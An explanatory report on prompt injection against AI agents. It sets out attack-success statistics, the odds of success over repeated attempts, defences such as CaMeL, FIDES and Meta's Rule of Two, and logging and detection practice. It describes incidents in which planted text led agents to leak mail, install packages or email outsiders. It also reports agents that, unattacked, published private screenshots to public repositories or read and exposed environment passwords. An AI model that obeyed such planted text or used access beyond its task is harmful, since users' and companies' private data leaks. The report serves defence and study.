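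Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate figures for different settings, according to VentureBeat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August update to OpenAI's card.

| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
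| The same, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hostile text typed by the user | Rate per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hostile text in content the agent reads | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

The same Claude model looks either immune or badly exposed to injected instructions depending on the task, so someone choosing a model for office work would learn little from its coding result. After 200 attempts, the safeguards had prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that succeeded without them.

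In OpenAI's tests, text hidden in emails, web pages or files succeeded about 75 times as often as text that a user typed. Hidden text is the route that matters for data theft by strangers. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, with attack success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI measured these rates in test environments, so they are not the chance of a breach at a customer.

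Newer models appear to resist injected instructions better than earlier ones. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that summarised Anthropic's June card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Google reports that further training has reduced successful attacks on Gemini without making it worse at ordinary work, but *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) gives no success rate that a customer could compare with those for other models.

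The numbers also go out of date quickly. By 11 November, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card that day in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The Opus 4.6 results were then nine months old.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A success rate of 1% sounds reassuring until the attacker tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

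1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, that chance would be about 98%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one company in a hundred has a weak configuration that never stops the attack, while the other 99 always stop it. An attacker who writes a hundred times to one randomly chosen company still has only a 1% chance of success, but one who writes once to each company is certain to reach the weak one.

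The Opus 4.6 results show this effect. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% well before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some test situations were much harder than others and repeated attempts at the hard ones added little.

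An attacker who learns from failure can do better than the formula predicts. In the 2025 study, the automated attack on Data Sentinel did poorly at first but improved sharply after a few rounds. Even if resending the same text achieves nothing, changing a few words may raise the success rate from 0% to 100%, as it did for GPT-4o.

What a published percentage counts also matters, because different readings would lead a security team to quite different decisions. The 0.41% for Fable 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If it is the share of single attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, that chance is 0.41%.

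The outside test of three Claude models in auto mode recorded no successes in 720 attempts, but at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have roughly a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

Failed attempts can give the early warning that David C described, but only if the attacker practises on the company itself. An attacker can instead buy an account for the same product, refine the attack there, and then send the company a single email, so the absence of blocked attempts is little evidence against a targeted attack.

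### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors try to judge text by its effect on the agent. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that steps in each time a tool returns something, before the agent acts on it. It saves the agent's state and reruns the next step under four sets of conditions, for example with any instructions removed from the outside text. These trial runs have no real effects. If the proposed action disappears when the outside text changes, that text was probably responsible. The detector then cleans the text and lets the agent continue the user's task.

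In the main AgentDojo test, which used three families of attack, no attack succeeded against AgentSentry, while the best competing defence for each model let through 1.5% to 7.3%. With AgentSentry, the agent completed 76% of user tasks under attack, and false alarms occurred in 2% to 5% of harmless cases. Zhang and colleagues examined adaptive attacks separately. The defences in the 2025 study also started with attack success rates close to zero, so independent attempts to break AgentSentry would be more informative than another good score on the benchmark.

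Yu and colleagues limit what the model reads. Before each tool call, a model states what data it expects and in what format. It then passes on only the matching part of the result, so a request for an email address returns the address and not the comments stored beside it. This works well for dates and addresses but less well when the user wants a summary of a whole message. For long text, they check whether reading it prompts the model to call a tool, and if so remove the passage responsible. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, but the tests used three fixed attacks that came with AgentDojo.

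Another approach detects attacks hidden in tool descriptions. An agent reads and trusts the description of every tool it can use, so an attacker who publishes a tool can put instructions in its description that may influence the agent even if it never uses the tool. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, have a model summarise what the tool's code does and compare the summary with the description. A description that asks for something the code does not do is suspicious.

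The test covered 503 tools, 377 of which had poisoned descriptions. The best model classified 93.8% correctly, missing 16 poisoned tools and wrongly flagging 15 of the 126 harmless ones. Calling every tool poisoned would have scored 75%, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. But detectors that read only the description did far worse. One missed 61% of the poisoned tools, and another caught them all but also flagged 91% of the harmless ones.

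In practice most tools are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 tools were poisoned, the same error rates would produce nine or ten correct alarms and about 118 false ones, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real. That may be acceptable when a company reviews a few new tools a month, but hardly for automatic blocking.

The method also needs the source code, which companies that run tools on their own servers may not provide. Its accuracy depends heavily on the model used, and the weakest of the five that Song and colleagues tried scored 23%. They did not test the method against attackers who alter the code or its comments to mislead the check.

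### Whether a complete fix is possible

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that the flaw may never be fully removed, because a language model does not separate its owner's words from a stranger's. The broken defences fit this argument but don't prove it, since a later generation of methods might do better. There is a limited precedent in image recognition, where training on a fixed set of misleading pictures failed, but training with a program that kept generating new ones gave meaningful protection, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. Even then, Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence in experiments does not prove that nobody will break it.

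Google does not claim a complete fix either. Gavish writes that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tests, outside researchers and public reports. It generates variants of each, retrains its detectors and models on them, and measures the results with each defence on and off. It keeps some variants out of the training data for these measurements. Those variants are still based on attacks Google already knows about, so the measurements do not cover new kinds of attack until someone finds them.

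The vendors' better argument for layers is that each one makes an attack take more effort. Some evidence supports this. Safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 even after 200 attempts, and the ShadowLeak researchers needed several rounds to get personal data out of ChatGPT. An attacker with no particular target may move on to an easier victim.

The argument is weaker against an attacker who wants a particular company's data, and weaker still once a working injection exists, because others can copy and adapt it with little effort. The 2025 study excluded attacker effort by design, so it doesn't show how much each layer adds. A security team that relies on attacks being laborious should ask vendors for attack success rates by number of attempts, from tests where the attacker can revise the injection between attempts.

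Defenses that do not have to interpret the text are more predictable. Google's include user confirmation, URL sanitization, and limits on which tools an agent may use in sequence. The Copilot leaks showed that such defenses can also fail. CaMeL, a design that limits what untrusted data can influence, builds the whole agent around controls of this kind.

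## CaMeL, a design that limits what untrusted data can influence

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a design in which an agent decides on its steps before it reads any untrusted content. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. While detectors and training are meant to stop a model from obeying hostile text, CaMeL uses ordinary software to limit the consequences when a model obeys it anyway.

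### Two models, an interpreter and a set of policies

Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the design extends his own Dual LLM pattern of 2023, which splits an agent's work between two models. CaMeL has four parts:

- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but none of the text that the tools return. It writes a program, in a restricted version of the language Python, that sets out the steps of the task.
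- The quarantined model reads untrusted text when the program calls for it, for example to find an address in an email. It has no tools, and the program can require its answer to fit a format, such as an email address.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
- The policies are short functions that the interpreter runs before each tool call. A policy receives the name of the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason.

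The labels are the "capabilities" in the name. In Hardy's article, a capability was an object that gave its holder access to a file, but in CaMeL it is a tag on a piece of data.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of labels and policies. The description of a calendar event is labeled trusted only if the user wrote it, and who may read it depends on who was invited. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

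The split can also improve privacy. Finding an address in a message is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the planner then receives the user's request but not the contents of the mailbox.

### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user asks her agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The planner might write this program:

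```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An attacker has added text to the notes that leads the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Under the Dual LLM pattern alone, the document would go to the attacker. The program is the one the user needed, but one of its values is wrong. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw, and Willison writes that he had not known of it.

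CaMeL's labels address this problem. Suppose Carol also attended the meeting and can read the notes, but only the user and Bob can read the document.

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The notes file, which other people can edit | User, Bob, Carol |
| name | The notes, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| address | The notes, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
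| document | The company's files, selected by a name from the notes | User, Bob |

The first four lines only read data, so the interpreter runs them. Before running the last line, it checks the policy for sending email, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. The attacker is not one of the document's permitted readers, so the interpreter stops before sending the email. The check would pass with Bob's real address.

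Willison describes a simpler policy that accepts known addresses and prompts the user about any others. It would also catch the attacker's address, but it would prompt her about Bob's real address if he was not yet in her contacts.

If the planted text changed the document's name instead, neither policy would stop Bob from receiving the wrong file, as long as he was allowed to read it.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

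Untrusted text may determine which of a CaMeL program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a branch or a step. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Every tool call must also satisfy the policies, whatever values the text has supplied.

At Cline, a bug report's title led an agent to install a package. A CaMeL program for the same job might read the report, have the quarantined model sort it into a category, and post a reply. A hostile title could not add an installation command to that program, though it could still produce a foolish reply.

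The guarantee holds only if the labels are right, the interpreter carries them along correctly, and the policies cover every harmful use of a tool. The user's request must also be free of malicious instructions, which it may not be if she has pasted in text from a hostile website.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a label. They also note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, as its designers had acknowledged. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, and verified its tracking rules with the proof-checking program Lean. The proof still assumes that developers label the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

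### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The revised CaMeL paper reports that an agent using CaMeL solved 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026). Other teams have since run CaMeL and got lower figures. Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing design, adapted CaMeL's published code. Garby and colleagues ran only the banking tasks, both with and without the policies.

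| Test | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|
| Revised CaMeL paper | 77% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all 97 tasks | 51% |
| *SecureClaw*, all 97 tasks | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies off | 67% or 71%, depending on the model |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | 37.5% with either model |

The models and settings differ, so the spread does not mean that the original figure was wrong, but it is a reason for a company not to expect 77% from its own installation.

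The security results agree much better. None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw*'s test succeeded against CaMeL. Garby and colleagues also found no successful attacks in the 588 attacked runs they completed with the policies on. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs.

Most of the protection in the banking test therefore came from planning in advance. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain. The policies stopped few further attacks and kept the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could complete without them. They might help more against an attacker who targets the values in a program, as in the example with Bob's address. Vaughan (2026) warns that developers tested CaMeL and similar systems on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the same kind of test that had made the twelve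 broken defences look strong.

CaMeL also uses many tokens and is slow to run. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, the most of any defence tested. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than filters and protective prompts, because a program is usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

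In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 of the 97 programs ran but did not do what the user wanted. A more capable planner might reduce that number. The policies blocked at least 17 more tasks, even though there was no attack.

Better models will not help with tasks whose steps are written in the untrusted text. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. A program written before the file is read cannot specify those steps. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policies, the planner worked around this by writing a loop that would carry out any action listed in the file. This gave control back to whoever had written the file, and the attack succeeded both times.

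### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets an agent adjust its plan as it works. Information-flow control is an older field of computer security in which software labels data and restricts where it may go. FIDES gives each value an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (the set of people who may read it).

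When the agent combines two values, the result is untrusted if either of them was. Its permitted readers are the people who could read both:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES applies two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that action, and it may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Developers can combine or relax these policies for a particular tool, for instance by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message.

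CaMeL's planner writes the whole program at the start, while the FIDES planner chooses one step at a time and sees trusted results. The software hides untrusted values and gives the planner only their names. Suppose a user asks the agent to check her last three emails and add any meeting request to her calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides their contents.
2. A quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request. The software allows only "yes" or "no".
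3. The planner looks at this answer. If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another hidden value.
4. The planner creates the calendar event from that hidden value.

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to hold instructions, so a policy can accept it even though it comes from untrusted text. But a stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar.

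The planner may also reveal a hidden text in full. From then on its whole context counts as untrusted, and the policies block most consequential actions.

In AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. The researchers had marked as untrusted every type of data that the benchmark's attacks use, so this result shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right. A company using FIDES would have to choose its labels without knowing in advance where an attacker will insert instructions.

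With the policies on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks in the four settings, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, o1, raised the result for travel booking from 41% to 68%. The agent must choose its steps based on what it reads in over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of the office tasks. The drop in completed tasks under such a design will therefore vary greatly with the type of work.

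FIDES also does not stop leaks through the order or choice of tool calls. ZombieAgent used this kind of leak, with ChatGPT's choice of link revealing something about the mailbox. Costa and colleagues accepted this limit because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every outgoing action once the agent had read anything private.

### Six simpler patterns

A developer who needs an agent for one narrow job often doesn't need a special interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build such agents, based on the principle that untrusted text must never be able to trigger a consequential action.

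| Pattern | Restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | A shop's chatbot sends a customer the link to her last order |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | An agent reads today's calendar and emails it to the user's boss |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Each model says whether one file is an invoice |
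| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted text only through placeholders | An agent emails an address that it never sees |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | A program formats the calendar and emails it |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | A customer cannot talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount |

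The patterns protect different things. In the calendar example, planted text can change the email's whole message but not its recipient, which was fixed beforehand. With map-reduce, a malicious file can at most be counted as an invoice.

The agents that leaked customer records from public enquiry forms could have used a design close to map-reduce, in which a separate model reads each enquiry and returns only a category. However, an agent built this way cannot take on tasks that its developers did not foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current kinds of language model.

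### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps developers decide what to take away from an agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work on its own. Its actions need approval from a person or some other reliable check.

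The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers actions that change things, such as deleting a file. A mail agent can satisfy the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, by having no access to sensitive data, or by sending only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent keeps its access to production systems, and a filter blocks untrusted input by checking who wrote each piece of text.

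An agent may also change its configuration partway through a session. It could search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any instructions planted in the web pages would still be in its context, but they could no longer make the agent send those files out.

The rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL because it needs no labels or special interpreter. It is also coarser because it classifies a whole session, whereas CaMeL can let an agent with all three properties proceed when the specific values involved are safe. Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it, and that the rule works poorly for background jobs where nobody is present to approve actions.

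### Writing policies and answering prompts

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, says that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to specify policies and keep them up to date. Willison shares this concern. After two decades of work on application security, he still finds the permission system of Amazon's cloud hard to master, and he doubts that ordinary users should have to think about such rules.

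CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a long task may run almost to the end before the interpreter blocks it for violating a policy. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before any tool runs. If it finds a path through the program that violates a policy, it returns that path to the planner, which can rewrite the program. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 policies they examined. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a file.

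CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a security-team scenario, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what CaMeLoT adds but is weak evidence of how often CaMeL would fail.

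A policy that asks about every unfamiliar address also causes approval fatigue, because it trains people to agree. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that ordinary agents ask for approval too. Researchers usually compare protected and unprotected agents as if a person approved everything the unprotected agent tried to do and gave the protected agent no help. When Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals instead, they found that basic information-flow labels reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the number of completed tasks.

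Their own agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES and knows the policies in advance, so it can choose steps that need no approval. It reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to confirm that a text can be trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but if the email is hostile, a careless approval authorises everything in it.

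### False content and tasks that resist planning

Text can mislead an agent even if it contains no instruction that conflicts with the user's. In Garby and colleagues' tests of Randori, the planner could mark untrusted data as acceptable when a task required it. With this setup, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models.

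Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Labels can show that the file is untrusted but not that the bill is false, so the software can either block every such payment or accept the risk. The CaMeL paper had already described the same case and treated it as outside what the design is meant to prevent.

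Open-ended work is harder still. An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen before each click, but a CaMeL planner is not allowed to. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it might meet, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each program was fallback code that a given run did not use.

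The resulting agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Small open models improved by up to 19%, apparently because of the careful planning.

Planted instructions could not add steps to these programs, but false images could change which of the existing steps the agent took. An advertisement that looked like a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to an attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL's policies do little to stop it because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed effect, and may log the user in or delete her data. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but found weaknesses in both checks.

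ChatGPT's Deep Research has a similar problem, because each page it reads helps determine which page it opens next. A fixed program would have stopped ShadowLeak's unplanned web request, but it would also have defeated much of the product's purpose.

### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, and CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically hold when they do. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie.

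The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data, and their programs did not change. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The text had lost its label when it passed between agents. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the untrusted values separately, so only the instruction reaches the receiving planner.

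A test of multi-CaMeL used a version of AgentDojo for several agents, without any policies, to measure the effect of planning alone. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The improvement over ordinary CaMeL was tiny in this test. The working attack on the three agents is stronger evidence for multi-CaMeL, since an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the most capable models.

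### Use in products

The code for CaMeL and FIDES is public, and Microsoft offers a tutorial for FIDES. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's Codex command-line program does not directly implement either design, though its sandbox and approvals follow some of the same older security principles. Shumailov gave a 2025 talk at Cambridge, *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?*, and was introduced there as the head of AI Sequrity, a company that builds tools to secure agents. Members of the company also took part in the 2026 work on screens and on multiple agents, so some CaMeL research now comes from people with a commercial interest in the design.

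Products can adopt part of CaMeL without the whole design. For example, OpenAI's Safe Url check resembles a CaMeL policy because it depends on where a web address came from, regardless of how a hostile email has influenced the model.

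## What the cases share and how an attack shows in the records

No defence stops every attack, so companies also need to recognise the ones that succeed. The table compares seven cases by what an investigator would want to know. For Cline, it gives the most likely path.

| Case | Untrusted source | Data or permission reached | Outward channel or command | Identity used | Who held the logs | What revealed it |
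|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Mail, chats and files | Image request through Teams | Employee | Mostly Microsoft | Researchers |
| SearchLeak | Link | Mailbox | Image request through Bing | Employee | Mostly Microsoft | Researchers |
| ShadowLeak | Email | Mailbox | Web request | User's connected account | OpenAI | Researchers |
| ShareLeak | Public form | Customer records | Email | Company's agent | Customer and Microsoft | Researchers |
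| Agentjacking | False error report | Developer's files and credentials | Shell command | Developer | Developer's company | Researchers |
| Cline | Issue title | Publishing token | Package installation, then an altered release | Build job, then the token | GitHub, npm and Cline | An outside monitor |
| Nx | Altered package | Passwords, keys and tokens | Upload to GitHub | Developer | Developer and GitHub | Public repositories in victims' accounts |

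In every case except Nx, the attacker could start by sending or posting text through a route that was open for good reasons. The agent then used permissions it already had, so most entries in an ordinary log would have looked acceptable on their own.

The cases differ in how scattered the evidence is. A ShadowLeak session contained the hostile email, the private message and the web request, all on OpenAI's servers. At Cline, the evidence was spread over 20 days and across an issue, two build jobs and a package registry. A monitor that examines one session at a time could catch an attack like ShadowLeak, but at Cline it would have detected only an odd package installation.

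Researchers revealed five of the seven weaknesses, and those five are little evidence of whether a company would notice a real attack. Cline and Nx were real attacks, and both left public evidence. An attack that emailed one customer file to a stranger would leave none, so the known attacks are probably not typical.

### What to record

To explain an attack, an investigator has to connect the agent's action to the text that prompted it. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring software, has drafted conventions for recording what AI agents do. Each operation, such as a tool call or a document search, has its own record, called a span. The table compares the information an investigator needs with the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

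| Information | What it helps establish | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each text | Whether an outsider could have written it | Optional list of retrieved documents, each with at least an identifier and a relevance score |
| Tool name and call identifier | Which action the agent took | Recommended |
| Arguments and result | What the agent sent and received | Optional |
| Process started | What a command actually ran | No field in the tool-call record |
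| Destination | Where data went | No separate field, but the arguments may include it |
| Approval | Whether a person, a rule or a classifier allowed the action | No field in the tool-call record |
| Identity | Whose account or token the agent used | No field in the tool-call record |

By default, software that follows these conventions does not record the model's instructions, the user's messages or the model's output, because they are often sensitive and large. A default record of a data theft could show that the agent used its email tool, but not what it sent or to whom. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage with its own access rules and putting a reference to it in the span. That storage needs strong protection because it may hold a copy of every private document the agent has read.

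TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that companies also need records of authorisation and approval, which the conventions do not yet cover. The format may still change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

An approval record can also be wrong. In July 2026 Manifold Security reported that another browser extension could imitate a user's click in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and make Claude read the user's email (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). If a log recorded only the click, the request would appear to come from the user. A log is more useful if it records how the approval arrived and exactly which action it covered.

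Process records have to come from outside the agent, since one tool call may run a script that starts many other programs. On Linux, eBPF lets small, verified programs observe events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to link an agent's traffic with its model to the processes and network activity that follow, with a performance overhead of under 3%. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a newer system that also connects an agent's actions to file and network events. Argus's enforcement runs in the kernel, so it is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with.

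### Common names for attacks

Teams can use two public catalogues to describe incidents in the same terms. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* defines technique AML.T0086, in which an attacker gets an agent's tool to send private data out through an action that looks legitimate, such as sending an email, changing a document or updating a customer record. The security company Zenity, which helped MITRE add agent techniques to ATLAS, also lists techniques for first collecting the data from a company's document store or through the agent's other tools.

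An ATLAS entry names an attack but may not show defenders where to look for it. For example, the page for AML.T0086 in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, lists no associated artifacts, such as files or network traffic.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* says the list draws on incidents from that year, including EchoLeak and the compromise of Amazon Q's extension. According to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), the list's categories include agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), unexpected code execution (ASI05) and memory poisoning (ASI06).

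The Cline compromise would fit at least four of these categories. A company that counts incidents by category should therefore allow several labels per incident, or its totals will depend on which label each analyst chose.

### A suspicious sequence

The most useful general sign of data theft is a sequence within one session:

1. The agent reads untrusted content.
2. It reads sensitive data.
3. It takes an outward action that the user's request does not explain.

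Suppose a sales manager asks for a summary of this week's enquiries. The agent reads a form from a stranger, opens the records of existing customers, and emails an address that nobody at the company has used before. The agent may have permission to do all three, but it only needed to read the form to write the summary.

A company can automate much of this check by labelling in advance which tools return outside text, read sensitive data or send something out. The check should not be too strict about order, because an agent may have read the sensitive data before the hostile text arrived. In EchoLeak, a single search could retrieve both. An attack that runs a destructive command may not read sensitive data, so the check for shell commands should require only untrusted content followed by an unexplained command.

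It is hard to decide which of an agent's actions the user's request explains. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares each action with the request by type, target and any limits the user set. Users rarely list every step, such as finding a file before uploading it, so *AgentTracer* also uses a knowledge base of supporting operations.

Agents also stray from requests when nobody is attacking them. Yao and colleagues examined 394 steps from 100 sessions without injected text and found that 25 departed from what the user had asked. Their method wrongly flagged 13 of the other 369, or 3.5%. Even a perfect check would have flagged about one step in 16, although no attacker caused any of them.

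Sometimes the same action fits both the user's request and an attack. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) describes false alarms in simulated Slack tasks where the user's request required the agent to read every channel, which was also the attacker's first step. An analyst could not tell the two apart until the agent did something else.

### Signs in answers, shells, pipelines and accounts

Some signs are specific to one part of a system, and all of them can have innocent explanations.

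| Where | Sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed answer | An image or link has private text in its address | Some ordinary links include a customer number or search term |
| Displayed answer | The browser loads an image unrelated to the question | The agent copied a logo from a source document |
| Shell | The agent installs a package after reading outside text | The user asked it to fix a missing package |
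| Shell | A command reads a credential file and contacts a new site | The developer is setting up a new server |
| Build pipeline | A job started by an outsider changes files that a release job later loads | The jobs share a cache to save time |
| Build pipeline | A release comes from a personal account | A maintainer published it by hand because the usual job was broken |
| Account | A new public repository or access token appears | The developer started an open project or connected a new tool |

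Harm can occur even when the explanation is innocent. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that AI coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images on GitHub, from developers at over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked for screenshots with their proposed code changes, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach pictures, so the agents created public repositories for the pictures and linked to them. Some screenshots showed customer billing records.

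This would look much like the Nx attack to a monitor, because in both cases a developer's account created a public repository and uploaded private data. An alert would have been useful in either case, although only the Nx case involved theft. The user's request and the process record would show the difference.

Agents can also read secrets without being attacked. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant could not find a configuration file during a routine review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Saved settings can make secrets public too. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes research by the security company Apiiro into commands that Claude Code users had approved with "don't ask again". The saved approvals exposed 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database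 passwords and login keys. A stolen password used months later could therefore have come from an old settings file, in which case there would be no hijacked session to find.

### Why most alerts would be false

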